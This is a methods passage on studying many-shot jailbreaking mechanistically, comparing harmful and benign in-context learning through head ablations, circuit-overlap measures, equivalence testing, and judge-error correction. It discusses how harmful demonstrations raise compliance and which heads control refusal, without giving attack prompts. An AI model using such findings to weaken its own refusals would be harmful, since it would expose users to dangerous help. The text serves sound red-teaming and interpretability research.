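- The damage may affect different routes into or out of a shared process. One set of heads might recognise requests about fraud and another might produce Finnish words, while the same heads learn from both kinds of demonstration.
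- Anyone who examines enough patients, or enough sets of heads, will find some double dissociations by chance. The sets must come from the selection tasks and show the same pattern on the test tasks.
- A damaged system is not the original system minus one part, because the remaining parts may change what they do.

The table shows the effects of removing different kinds of head. After each removal, the experimenter should also check that the model has not become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

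| Heads removed | Compliance after harmful demonstrations | Comparator task after benign demonstrations | Refusal without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared learning heads | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Refusal heads | Rises | Little change | Weakens |
| Heads for harmful learning only | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Heads for benign learning only | Little change | Falls | Little change |

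Shared learning with separate refusal predicts the patterns in the first two rows but not the last two, which would point to separate mechanisms.

Even if harmful and benign learning share a mechanism, ablation could still find a head that appears to serve only harmful learning. Once the model has learned the pattern of compliance, some head may have to carry that information to the part of the model that controls refusal. Removing that head would lower compliance without affecting the comparator task. To detect this, the experimenter can reuse the "Answer:" marker in the harmful demonstrations, with a model that copies the marker even when it refuses. If the model still copies the marker after the ablation, it is still learning from the harmful demonstrations, and the removed head only connected that learning to refusal.

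### Equal drops and unequal damage

Suppose that removing a set of heads lowers accuracy on the comparator task from 95% to 65% and compliance with harmful requests from 50% to 20%. Both fall by 30 percentage points, which looks like equal damage. In log-odds, the changes are

benign: log(0.65/0.35) − log(0.95/0.05) = 0.62 − 2.94 = −2.33

harmful: log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.50/0.50) = −1.39 − 0 = −1.39

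On this scale the benign task lost more. As a share of the original score, however, the harmful task lost more, with compliance falling 60% and the benign score falling 32%. All three conclusions come from the same four numbers.

Subtracting each task's score without demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose these baseline scores are 50% for the comparator task and 5% for compliance, and the ablation doesn't change them. Before the ablation, the demonstrations added 45 percentage points to each score, or 2.94 in log-odds, so the two effects were equal on both scales. The ablation removes two-thirds of each effect in percentage points, but in log-odds it removes 79% of the benign effect and 47% of the harmful one.

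The better scale depends on how heads affect the model's answers. Log-odds are the natural choice if each head adds a fixed amount to an answer's logit, because removing the head then subtracts the same amount wherever the model started. Percentages are more natural if the model either adopts the demonstrated behaviour completely or ignores it, because the drop is then the share of prompts on which the model stopped adopting it. Nobody knows which description fits many-shot jailbreaking better.

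The average change in log-odds can also be misleading, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. Accuracy changes only when answers switch between right and wrong. In one model that Wang tested, removing a group of heads lowered the average log-odds of the right answer by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

Equal drops in percentage points are therefore weak evidence of equal damage, and a claim of selective damage is weak if the difference disappears in log-odds. Choosing the number of demonstrations so that both tasks start from the same score can reduce the problem. If compliance and comparator accuracy both start at 60% and fall to 25% and 40% respectively, compliance has fallen further on any of these scales. The scores without demonstrations should match too, which is harder to arrange.

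Another way is to compare two ablations within each task. Suppose compliance is 20% after removing set 1 and 45% after removing set 2, while comparator accuracy is 80% and 60%, respectively. Set 1 then matters more for compliance and set 2 matters more for the comparator task, and rescaling the scores cannot change that. If both tasks drew on a single pool of capacity, the ablation that destroyed more of it would lower both scores more. These results therefore rule out a single pool, although the two sets could still be different routes into or out of a shared process.

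### Heads that compensate and heads that cancel out

A head may be important in the intact model even if removing it alone changes nothing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label handwritten characters from examples, which it did almost perfectly. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in its second layer lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made virtually no difference. The model still got about 98% right when the strongest head was the only one left in that layer, and it did equally well with only the other seven. Singh and colleagues warn that removing heads one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts that do perform the function.

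In that model, the other heads were already doing the same job. Later parts of a model can also change their behaviour in response to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation for single heads. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have made up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found compensation on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, varied widely from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the loss.

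Compensation could create a false single dissociation. Training on ordinary text often rewards learning from benign patterns, so benign learning may have more backup heads than harmful learning. Removing heads that serve both would then damage only harmful learning. The opposite is also possible, since hundreds of harmful demonstrations give backup heads more examples to use than ten benign ones. Using equal numbers of demonstrations for both tasks would remove that difference.

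An experimenter can look for hidden contributions in several ways. One is to remove larger and larger groups of heads and see whether the damage suddenly increases once the backups are gone. Another is to remove a whole group and restore its heads one at a time, which shows what each can do without the others. The experimenter can also hold all later components at their original outputs while removing a head, which prevents compensation but measures only the head's direct contribution to the answer.

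A group of heads can also appear unimportant because its members' effects cancel out. Wang found that some candidate function-vector heads support the right answer and others suppress it. On one rule family in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them unchanged. These roles depended on the task, since a group that suppressed right answers on a rule task supported them on antonyms. The heads that rank highly for harmful demonstrations may include some that push towards compliance and others towards refusal. The experimenter should therefore measure the direction of each head's effect on the selection tasks and remove the two groups separately.

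## Comparing whole circuits

An ablation can show that harmful and benign learning need the same ten attention heads, but those heads may pass information to different parts of the model in each case. Comparing circuits also covers the MLP layers and the connections between components. No published study appears to have compared a circuit for harmful demonstrations with one for benign demonstrations. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) found a circuit in Llama-2-7B-chat for agreeing to single adversarial prompts without demonstrations, but did not test whether removing it damaged other tasks.

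### How automated methods choose a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time is slow. Automated methods estimate the effect of each patch instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs a recipient prompt that produces the behaviour and a donor prompt that is almost the same but does not. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimated effect of patching is

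score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the recipient and donor prompts. L is the model's error on the behaviour, and the gradient ∇ᵥL measures how fast that error changes with the input to v. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The estimate fails where the gradient is close to zero. A model may give one answer such high probability that a small change to an edge has almost no effect, although replacing the whole activation would change the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient over five points on the path between the donor's token embeddings and the recipient's, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single gradient but changes how it passes back through the model, to bring the estimate closer to real patching.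 With any of these methods, the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring edges or nodes as the circuit.

For many-shot jailbreaking, the recipient could contain harmful demonstrations and the donor neutral ones, with both ending in the same request. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts token by token, so the prompts must have the same number of tokens. The embeddings halfway between a dialogue about fraud and one about gardening would not correspond to any text, and gradients measured there may mean little. The yes/no personality questions with reversed answers suit the method much better, but they may not trigger refusal.

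### Three ways to compare two circuits

The Jaccard index measures overlap. It divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a harmful circuit and a benign circuit each have 10 components and share 6, the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a circuit of 5 components that is entirely contained in a circuit of 50 scores only 0.1.

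Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. The experimenter runs the second task but replaces every activation outside the first task's circuit with its value on the donor prompt. Faithfulness is then

F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the score with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's score on the recipient prompt, and b′ is its score on the donor prompt. Suppose the logit difference between complying and refusing is 4.0 after harmful demonstrations and −2.0 after neutral ones. If the benign circuit alone gives 1.0, its faithfulness on the harmful task is (1.0 + 2.0)/(4.0 + 2.0) = 0.5. The harmful circuit's own faithfulness is the natural reference, since it may fall short of 1 too.

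Specificity concerns removal. Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in performance on task A after the experimenter removes task B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

If removing the harmful circuit lowers compliance by 40 percentage points, and removing the circuits for five other tasks lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 5 points. Compliance then depends on the harmful circuit only slightly more than on the other circuits.

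### What overlap can and can't predict

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two harmless tasks in GPT-2 Medium: completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and giving the colour of one object from a list. The circuits shared 25 heads, while four heads appeared only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit. Their Jaccard index is therefore 25 out of 32, or 78%.

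An intervention gave the best evidence that the overlap reflected a shared computation. In the name task, some heads steer later heads away from the wrong name. In the colour task, the same heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours, and the model got 49.6% of answers right. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the wrong colours. They did the same to another head, which directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

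The comparison also included two less similar tasks. A circuit for choosing a later year shared 17–22% of its components with the other circuits, and one for recalling capital cities shared 25%. These percentages use the smaller circuit as the denominator, so they would be roughly 0.1 or less on the Jaccard index, far below the overlap of 0.78.

Low overlap is harder to interpret. In GPT-2 Large, the name and colour tasks shared five of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, yet several of the name task's heads performed the same function on the colour task without ranking in its top ten. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes for doing the same thing. Many-shot jailbreaking affects models far larger than GPT-2 XL, so harmful and benign learning could share a computation in those models and still have few top-ranked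 heads in common.

Hanna and colleagues showed that moderate overlap can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") and a circuit for matching a capital to its country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap figure can't represent both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it perform other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (r = 0.86 for nodes), but largely because circuits with very low overlap failed on each other's tasks and circuits with very high overlap succeeded.

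A harmful–benign comparison therefore needs to use circuits of equal size and test each one on the other's task. It should also report the faithfulness of circuits of the same size from unrelated tasks, in case any circuit that large does fairly well.

The two measures can support different conclusions about the same tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with five that use language to reason or recall facts. In five models, the circuits for the form tasks overlapped with one another barely more than with the circuits for the reasoning and recall tasks. But they performed each other's tasks better than the reasoning and recall tasks.

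### Li and Subramani's test of specificity

High overlap between two circuits is not evidence of a shared mechanism if every circuit contains the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of a science exam. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

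For each task, they scored components on 1,000 examples and took the top 10% in each example as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components (between 234 and 1,188 per model), and again with single MLP neurons (between about 229,000 and 350,000 per model).

Li and Subramani set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of its own task and of the other five. As a control, they also removed the same number and type of components, chosen at random from outside the circuit. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for consistency, where it gives medians.

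| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap under mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Extra damage compared with random removal, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Consistency: share of one example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

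Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were stable but not specific to a task. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they fitted few individual examples, since a typical example's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task.

Much of the overlap between the larger circuits came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means a head is idle. The other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

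The specificity gap of 0.7 points may partly reflect how many MLP blocks EAP-IG selected. Its circuits in Gemma 2 2B contained around 20 or more of the model's 26 blocks. Removing that many would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, so no gap could appear whichever circuit was removed. RelP selected about half as many blocks or fewer in the two Gemma models, where the gap averaged about 13 points. The gap was close to zero in the other three models.

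The matched random control has a related weakness. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit included all 28 MLP blocks, so the control could not include any. In such cases the random removal is too mild, so the 56% in the table probably overstates how much these circuits matter. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the random control.

### The size of the unit

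Some of the specificity of neuron circuits may come from ablating a small part of the model rather than from using a small unit. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contained 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, whereas the circuits of heads and blocks contained about 10% of the components. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons selected in each example from 10% to 30%, the average gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. An experimenter should therefore compare units of different sizes at several circuit sizes, if possible including sizes at which ablation does equal damage to the model's general performance.

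Neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, which is a serious omission for in-context learning. Even if harmful and benign demonstrations activated different neurons, the same heads could still have processed both. The experimenter could include heads in the neuron circuits, or report separate comparisons for heads, MLP blocks, and neurons.

Li and Subramani also tested circuits in Gemma 2 2B made of features, which a separate network learns from the residual stream, each meant to correspond to one concept. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On the name task, removing the 256 features that appeared in most examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encoded the sentence template, while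 the features that identified the name differed between examples.

The same could easily happen with harmful demonstrations. Features that recur across a hundred harmful dialogues may encode the layout of a request followed by a list of instructions, and benign dialogues with that layout would share them. Requiring a feature to appear in most examples would then keep the features that encode format and discard those that carry the harmful pattern in each prompt.

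### The choice of method

EAP-IG and RelP often identified different heads and blocks as important. Their circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Low overlap between a harmful circuit found with EAP-IG and a benign circuit found with RelP could therefore be due more to the methods than to the model.

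Smaller choices matter as well:

- *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how EAP-IG combined scores across examples and what it substituted for the original activations. In one task on a Llama model, the resulting circuit had a Jaccard index of just 0.086 with the median circuit.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran EAP several times on the name task with different names in the sentences, and obtained different circuits.
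- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits for the same task. It also cites earlier evidence that EAP-IG circuits change when researchers draw a new sample of examples from the same source.

Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted separate circuits for different bands of inputs to one task. At every size, the EAP-IG circuits worked no better on their own band than on the others. For the smallest circuits this is weak evidence, because in the larger models they reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, and such poor performance on every band leaves little room for a difference between bands. But the result also held for larger circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour.

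Because of this instability, the experimenter needs to use the same method, settings and prompt template for both kinds of demonstration. As with task vectors, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the harmful examples is the most overlap to expect between the harmful and benign circuits.

### A proposed experiment

The unrelated tasks provide the floor. They should use the same dialogue format but require no learning from the demonstrations. For example, the prompt could contain neutral exchanges and end by asking for the capital of France, while the donor prompt asks about Spain. The invented figures below show how the conclusion could depend on the unit.

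| Circuits compared | Heads and MLP blocks | Heads alone | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the harmful examples | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Harmful and benign learning | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Harmful learning and unrelated tasks | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The 0.62 overlap in the first column is weak evidence of sharing, because unrelated tasks overlap with harmful learning almost as much. The overlap for heads alone is lower, at 0.42, but it is better evidence because it is well above the floor. The neurons provide little evidence, because even the two harmful halves hardly overlap. A researcher might therefore report separate mechanisms after studying only neurons, but would report a shared one after studying only heads.

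Overlap shows which components the circuits have in common but not whether those components matter. Li and Subramani addressed this by dividing each pair of circuits into a shared part, a part found only in the first circuit and a part found only in the second, and removing each part separately. For harmful and benign learning, the shared part needs a further division, because some of it will belong to the unrelated tasks' circuits too. That gives four sets to remove:

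- general components, which appear in the harmful, benign and unrelated circuits
- learning components, which appear in the harmful and benign circuits but not in the unrelated ones
- harmful-only components
- benign-only components

The experimenter removes each set of components, and a random set matched to it in number and type, then measures compliance after harmful demonstrations, performance on the comparator task, and performance on the unrelated tasks. If removing the learning components lowers the first two scores but not the third, harmful and benign learning share something more specific than the ability to process language. If removing them has no more effect than removing random ones, any overlap was probably incidental.

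If harmful and benign in-context learning use separate mechanisms, the harmful-only and benign-only sets should show a double dissociation: disabling either set should impair its own kind of learning but not the other. As with single heads, tests without demonstrations can show whether the harmful-only set contains components that control refusal.

Finding a component in only one circuit is poor evidence that it serves only one task, because it may rank just inside the cut-off for harmful prompts and just outside it for benign ones. When Li and Subramani removed the components exclusive to one task's circuit, performance on the other tasks generally fell at least as much as performance on that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. This suggests the method can detect specific components when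 they exist. Keeping only components found in both halves of the data would remove some of the noise.

These circuits also came from tasks with brief answers, in models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for long harmful replies.

### General-purpose parts as the mechanism

Subtracting every component that unrelated tasks also use assumes that only task-specific mechanisms are worth finding. In reply to their own criticism, Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general-purpose components and use them for many tasks, and that in-context learning may work precisely because a model can apply the same retrieval operations in any context. If so, the shared components would be worth studying for their own sake.

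The reply is especially strong here because, if harmful and benign learning fully share a mechanism, the harmful circuit should look like every other circuit for learning from demonstrations. If the unrelated tasks included inventing plurals or sorting words from examples, subtracting their circuits could remove the heads that process the demonstrations. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that harmful and benign learning had nothing important in common.

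Two groups of control tasks can separate these possibilities, those that require learning from demonstrations and those that don't, such as recalling capitals. If the harmful circuit overlaps equally with the circuits for both groups, the shared parts are probably general language machinery. If it overlaps much more with the first group's circuits than with the second's, and about as much as the first group's circuits overlap with each other, many-shot jailbreaking probably uses the model's ordinary machinery for learning from examples.

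Shared components would still not show that a defence must damage benign learning. Li and Subramani warn that their results apply less directly to safety interventions on directions in activation space than to those on whole components. One head could carry "answer in Finnish" along one direction and "comply with harmful requests" along another. Removing the head would disrupt both, but removing only the second direction might leave the Finnish answers intact.

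## Sample sizes, repeated measurements and claims of no difference

If harmful and benign learning share a mechanism, some pairs of measurements should be about equal. For example, removing the shared heads should damage both kinds of learning to a similar degree. Testing for a difference between the two drops in performance and getting p = 0.3 does not confirm this prediction, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data provide no strong evidence of a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that the true difference may be negligible, or the experiment may be too small or too noisy to detect a large one. If researchers counted non-significant results as evidence of sharing, they would find such evidence most often in the smallest experiments, because those are the least able to detect a difference.

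*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* contains an inference of this kind. For the final OLMo model, the coefficient for benign demonstrations was −0.012 with p = 0.11, and Dai and Patel concluded that compliance depended only on the number of harmful demonstrations. They may be right, but the precision of the estimate is better evidence for this than the lack of significance. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.007 and a 90% confidence interval from about −0.024 to 0. If that standard error is sound, OLMo is very unlikely to have an effect as large as Llama's, which had a coefficient of −0.178.

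### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test can support a claim that two effects are nearly the same. The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual procedure then tests two null hypotheses about the true difference D:

D ≤ −δ and D ≥ +δ

Rejecting both one-sided null hypotheses at the 5% level supports the conclusion that D lies between −δ and +δ. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for D falls entirely within that range.

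The margin should come from the size of effect that a rival explanation predicts. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscle. If acidification would have to be about 0.3 pH units to explain the weakness, showing that it is smaller than 0.1 units counts against that explanation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) similarly uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

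An invented ablation experiment shows how this works. In a pilot, the experimenter removes heads selected for one benign task, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.5 more on that task than on an unrelated benign one. Since separate mechanisms might produce a difference of about that size, the experimenter sets the margin at a third of it, ±0.5. The main experiment removes the heads that rank highly for both harmful and benign learning. Compliance falls by 1.8 and the comparator score by 1.6, a difference of 0.2. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

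| Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.58 to 0.98 | −0.46 to 0.86 | Inconclusive |
| 0.15 | −0.09 to 0.49 | −0.05 to 0.45 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.33 | Equivalent, though the difference is significant |

Reducing the standard error from 0.40 to 0.15 takes about seven times as many independent observations. Equivalent drops on the two tasks would still not be enough to show a shared mechanism, because removing heads that affect neither task would also give a difference of zero. Both drops must also be clearly larger than those from removing random heads.

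A margin chosen after seeing the data supports a weaker claim than one set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a margin an exclusion bound, meaning that it shows which effects the data rule out but doesn't establish equivalence. The calculation for OLMo gives a bound of this kind. Margins set in advance seem to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had one.

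Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. However, it allows for the estimate falling too close to the margin on only one side, so the actual chance is about 60%. Allowing for both sides gives

n = ((1.645 + 1.282)·√d / m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of items whose label changes between the two conditions. An experimenter could use this formula to plan a check that removing learning heads leaves refusal unchanged when there are no demonstrations. If 12% of requests changed label, the median rate in Singh's data on compressed models, a margin of ±5 points would need 412 requests and ±2 points would need 2,570. With 50 requests, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, the margin could be no tighter than about ±14 points. The rate for ablated models may be quite different, so a pilot should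 measure it.

Changes on individual items can also cancel out and leave the total the same. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in half of these the two models disagreed on more than 7% of items. An ablation could likewise leave compliance at 50% while changing which requests the model answers.

### What counts as one observation

An experiment on many-shot jailbreaking takes samples at five levels: test requests, sets of demonstrations, random orders of each set, tasks and models. More data at one level can't make up for too little at another. If 1,000 test requests all follow the same 64 demonstrations in the same order, the experiment measures the effect of that one prompt precisely, but it has only one sample from which to generalize about harmful demonstrations.

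Tasks and models are usually the scarcest units. Three comparator tasks are a sample of three from all benign learning, however many questions each contains. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sensibly averages repeated runs within each of ten models and then applies an equivalence test to the ten averages. But significance tests can be too lenient when there are few units. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that treat 11 to 20 models as the units give false positives 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With three tasks or two models, it is better to report each one separately and make no claim about other tasks or models.

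Treating repeated measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Dai and Patel's regression is open to the same criticism. For each model it pools about 42,000 responses, which come from 1,404 requests asked about 30 times each. If the model answers some requests readily and refuses others almost every time, a thirtieth response to an old request is less informative than a first response to a new one. The design effect measures the loss:

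design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

where k is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request. Dai and Patel do not report ρ, so the following figures are only an illustration. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 0.3 × 29 = 9.7. The 42,000 responses would then give about as much information on the average compliance rate as 4,300 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about 3.1 times the naive one.

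This correction does not carry over directly to the coefficient for benign demonstrations. Every request appears with every number of benign demonstrations, so a request that the model always answers raises compliance equally in all conditions and cancels out of the comparison. The naive standard error could even be too large, although it will be too small if benign demonstrations affect some requests much more than others. If the standard errors are multiplied by 3.1 anyway, as a rough stress test, the coefficients for Llama and Gemma are still more than seven standard errors from zero, while the small positive coefficient for GPT-OSS-20B is less than one standard error from zero. The 90% interval for OLMo would widen to −0.05 to 0.03, which still excludes an effect as large as Llama's.

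A mixed-effects model deals with the problem by giving each request its own terms:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + (β₂ + vᵢ)·log(N_b + 1) + uᵢ

As in the original regression, N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations. uᵢ represents how readily the model answers request i, and vᵢ represents how far the effect of benign demonstrations on that request differs from the average. The experimenter can add similar terms for demonstration sets and tasks. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes mixed-effects models as perhaps the best remedy but warns that they are easy to misuse.

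Resampling by request is simpler. The experimenter draws 1,404 requests at random with replacement, keeps all 30 or so responses to each, fits the original regression, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the coefficients gives the standard error. If many requests share a demonstration set, the experimenter must resample the sets as well.

Adding new requests usually improves precision more than repeating old ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For scores based on a single token, using the model's probability for that token removes the noise from sampling answers.

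### Many heads, and effects that are only just significant

If none of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads affected harmful learning, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 51 significant results. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00005. Dai and Patel applied it across the six total numbers of demonstrations they tested, but not across the four models. A stricter threshold produces fewer false discoveries but misses more real effects. If an experimenter then counts every head without a significant effect specific to harmful learning as shared, the correction will make sharing look more common than it is.

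Equivalence tests don't need a correction for multiple testing when the claim requires all of them to succeed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tests whether further training harms a model's abilities. It makes its overall claim only if scores on all three tasks stay within 5 points of where they started.

Selecting the largest of several estimates tends to overstate the effect. If an experimenter tests 32 layers that have no effect, and the errors in the estimates are independent, the largest estimate will be about two standard errors above zero on average. This is another reason to select heads and layers on different data from those used to estimate their effects.

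In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on repeating the last word of a four-word sequence. Huang picked the five heads whose removal hurt performance most on 100 examples, then removed each one on 100 new examples. The log-probability of the right word fell by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws in either control produced as large a drop.

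Disrupting the selected heads also damaged copying more than arithmetic, but it was uncertain whether this gap was larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The difference from random heads shrank by more than half in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274). Held-out data confirmed that the heads mattered for copying, but did not confirm that their effect was specific to it. A study of harmful learning could easily show that some heads matter for harmful learning and wrongly report that they are specific to it.

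Claims of a dissociation need a direct comparison of the two effects. Suppose removing some heads lowers the log-odds of compliance by 1.0 (p = 0.01) and the log-odds on the comparator task by 0.6 (p = 0.13), each with a standard error of 0.4. Only the first drop is significant, but the difference between them is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.57, which gives p = 0.48. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the error of inferring a difference between two effects because only one is significant as very common.

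In large samples, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles and found significant differences for four of them. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within its margin of 10. A tiny but significant difference between harmful and benign learning would likewise be poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Errors by the judge

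A judge model that labels responses as compliant or refusing will make some mistakes. If it labels a share s of compliant responses correctly and mislabels a share f of refusals as compliant, then

observed compliance = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where p is the true rate. When s and f are the same in two conditions, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 6 points appears as 4.8 and seems to fall within a margin of 5. Even consistent mistakes therefore favour a conclusion of no difference.

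A judge's mistakes can distort a comparison more when they vary between conditions. Suppose a model helps with half of the harmful requests and refuses the rest. After some heads are ablated, it helps with 20%, refuses 50% and writes nonsense in reply to the other 30%. A judge that counts everything except refusals as compliance will report 50% both times, so the ablated heads will seem to have no effect. Excluding the nonsense replies would give a compliance rate of 29%, and keeping them in the total but counting only real help as compliance would give 20%.

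Dai and Patel's results depend on such a rule, and they report no check of their judge's labels against human ones. The missing check matters less than it would after an ablation, because their experiments did not alter the model's internals. The comparator task can also cause labelling errors, since a judge may be worse at recognising refusals in Finnish.

Automatic scoring of benign tasks is no more reliable. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting answers from a model's outputs raised its measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. That was one model on one task, but the change was larger than any effect of compression in the study.

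The experimenter should use at least three labels: refusal, relevant help and neither. People who don't know the condition should label a random sample of responses from every condition, including each ablation. Their labels give separate estimates of s and f for each condition, and the corrected rate is (observed − f)/(s − f). The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in s and f, which can be large with only a hundred labelled responses.

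### What to write down beforehand

The choices of margin, heads, labels and exclusions can each change the conclusion, so the experimenter should make them before seeing the main results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used two pilot runs to settle its plan and froze it before the other six. For the invented ablation experiment, a short specification might read:

- Main contrast: the drop in compliance minus the drop in the comparator score, in log-odds, after removing the heads that rank highly for both. Selection and testing use different tasks and requests.
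- Margin: ±0.5, with both drops at least 1.0 larger than those from random heads.
- Sampling: the numbers of requests, demonstration sets, orders, tasks and models, with standard errors that allow for repeats at each level.
- Controls: random heads from the same layers, neutral text of equal length, unrelated tasks, and scores without demonstrations. A test on a small model confirms that the code removes the intended head. Huang found existing code that did not, and it picked five entirely different heads.
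- Exclusions: comparator tasks that the intact model does not learn from demonstrations, and ablations that damage its prediction of ordinary text beyond a stated limit. Nonsense responses stay in the data under their own label.

The specification should also state what would count against each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Full sharing | The 90% interval for the main contrast lies entirely outside ±0.5 |
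| Shared learning, separate refusal | Two sets of learning heads show a double dissociation on the test tasks, with both differences beyond the margin |
| Separate mechanisms | The main contrast meets both conditions for the margin, and the same ablation spares unrelated tasks |
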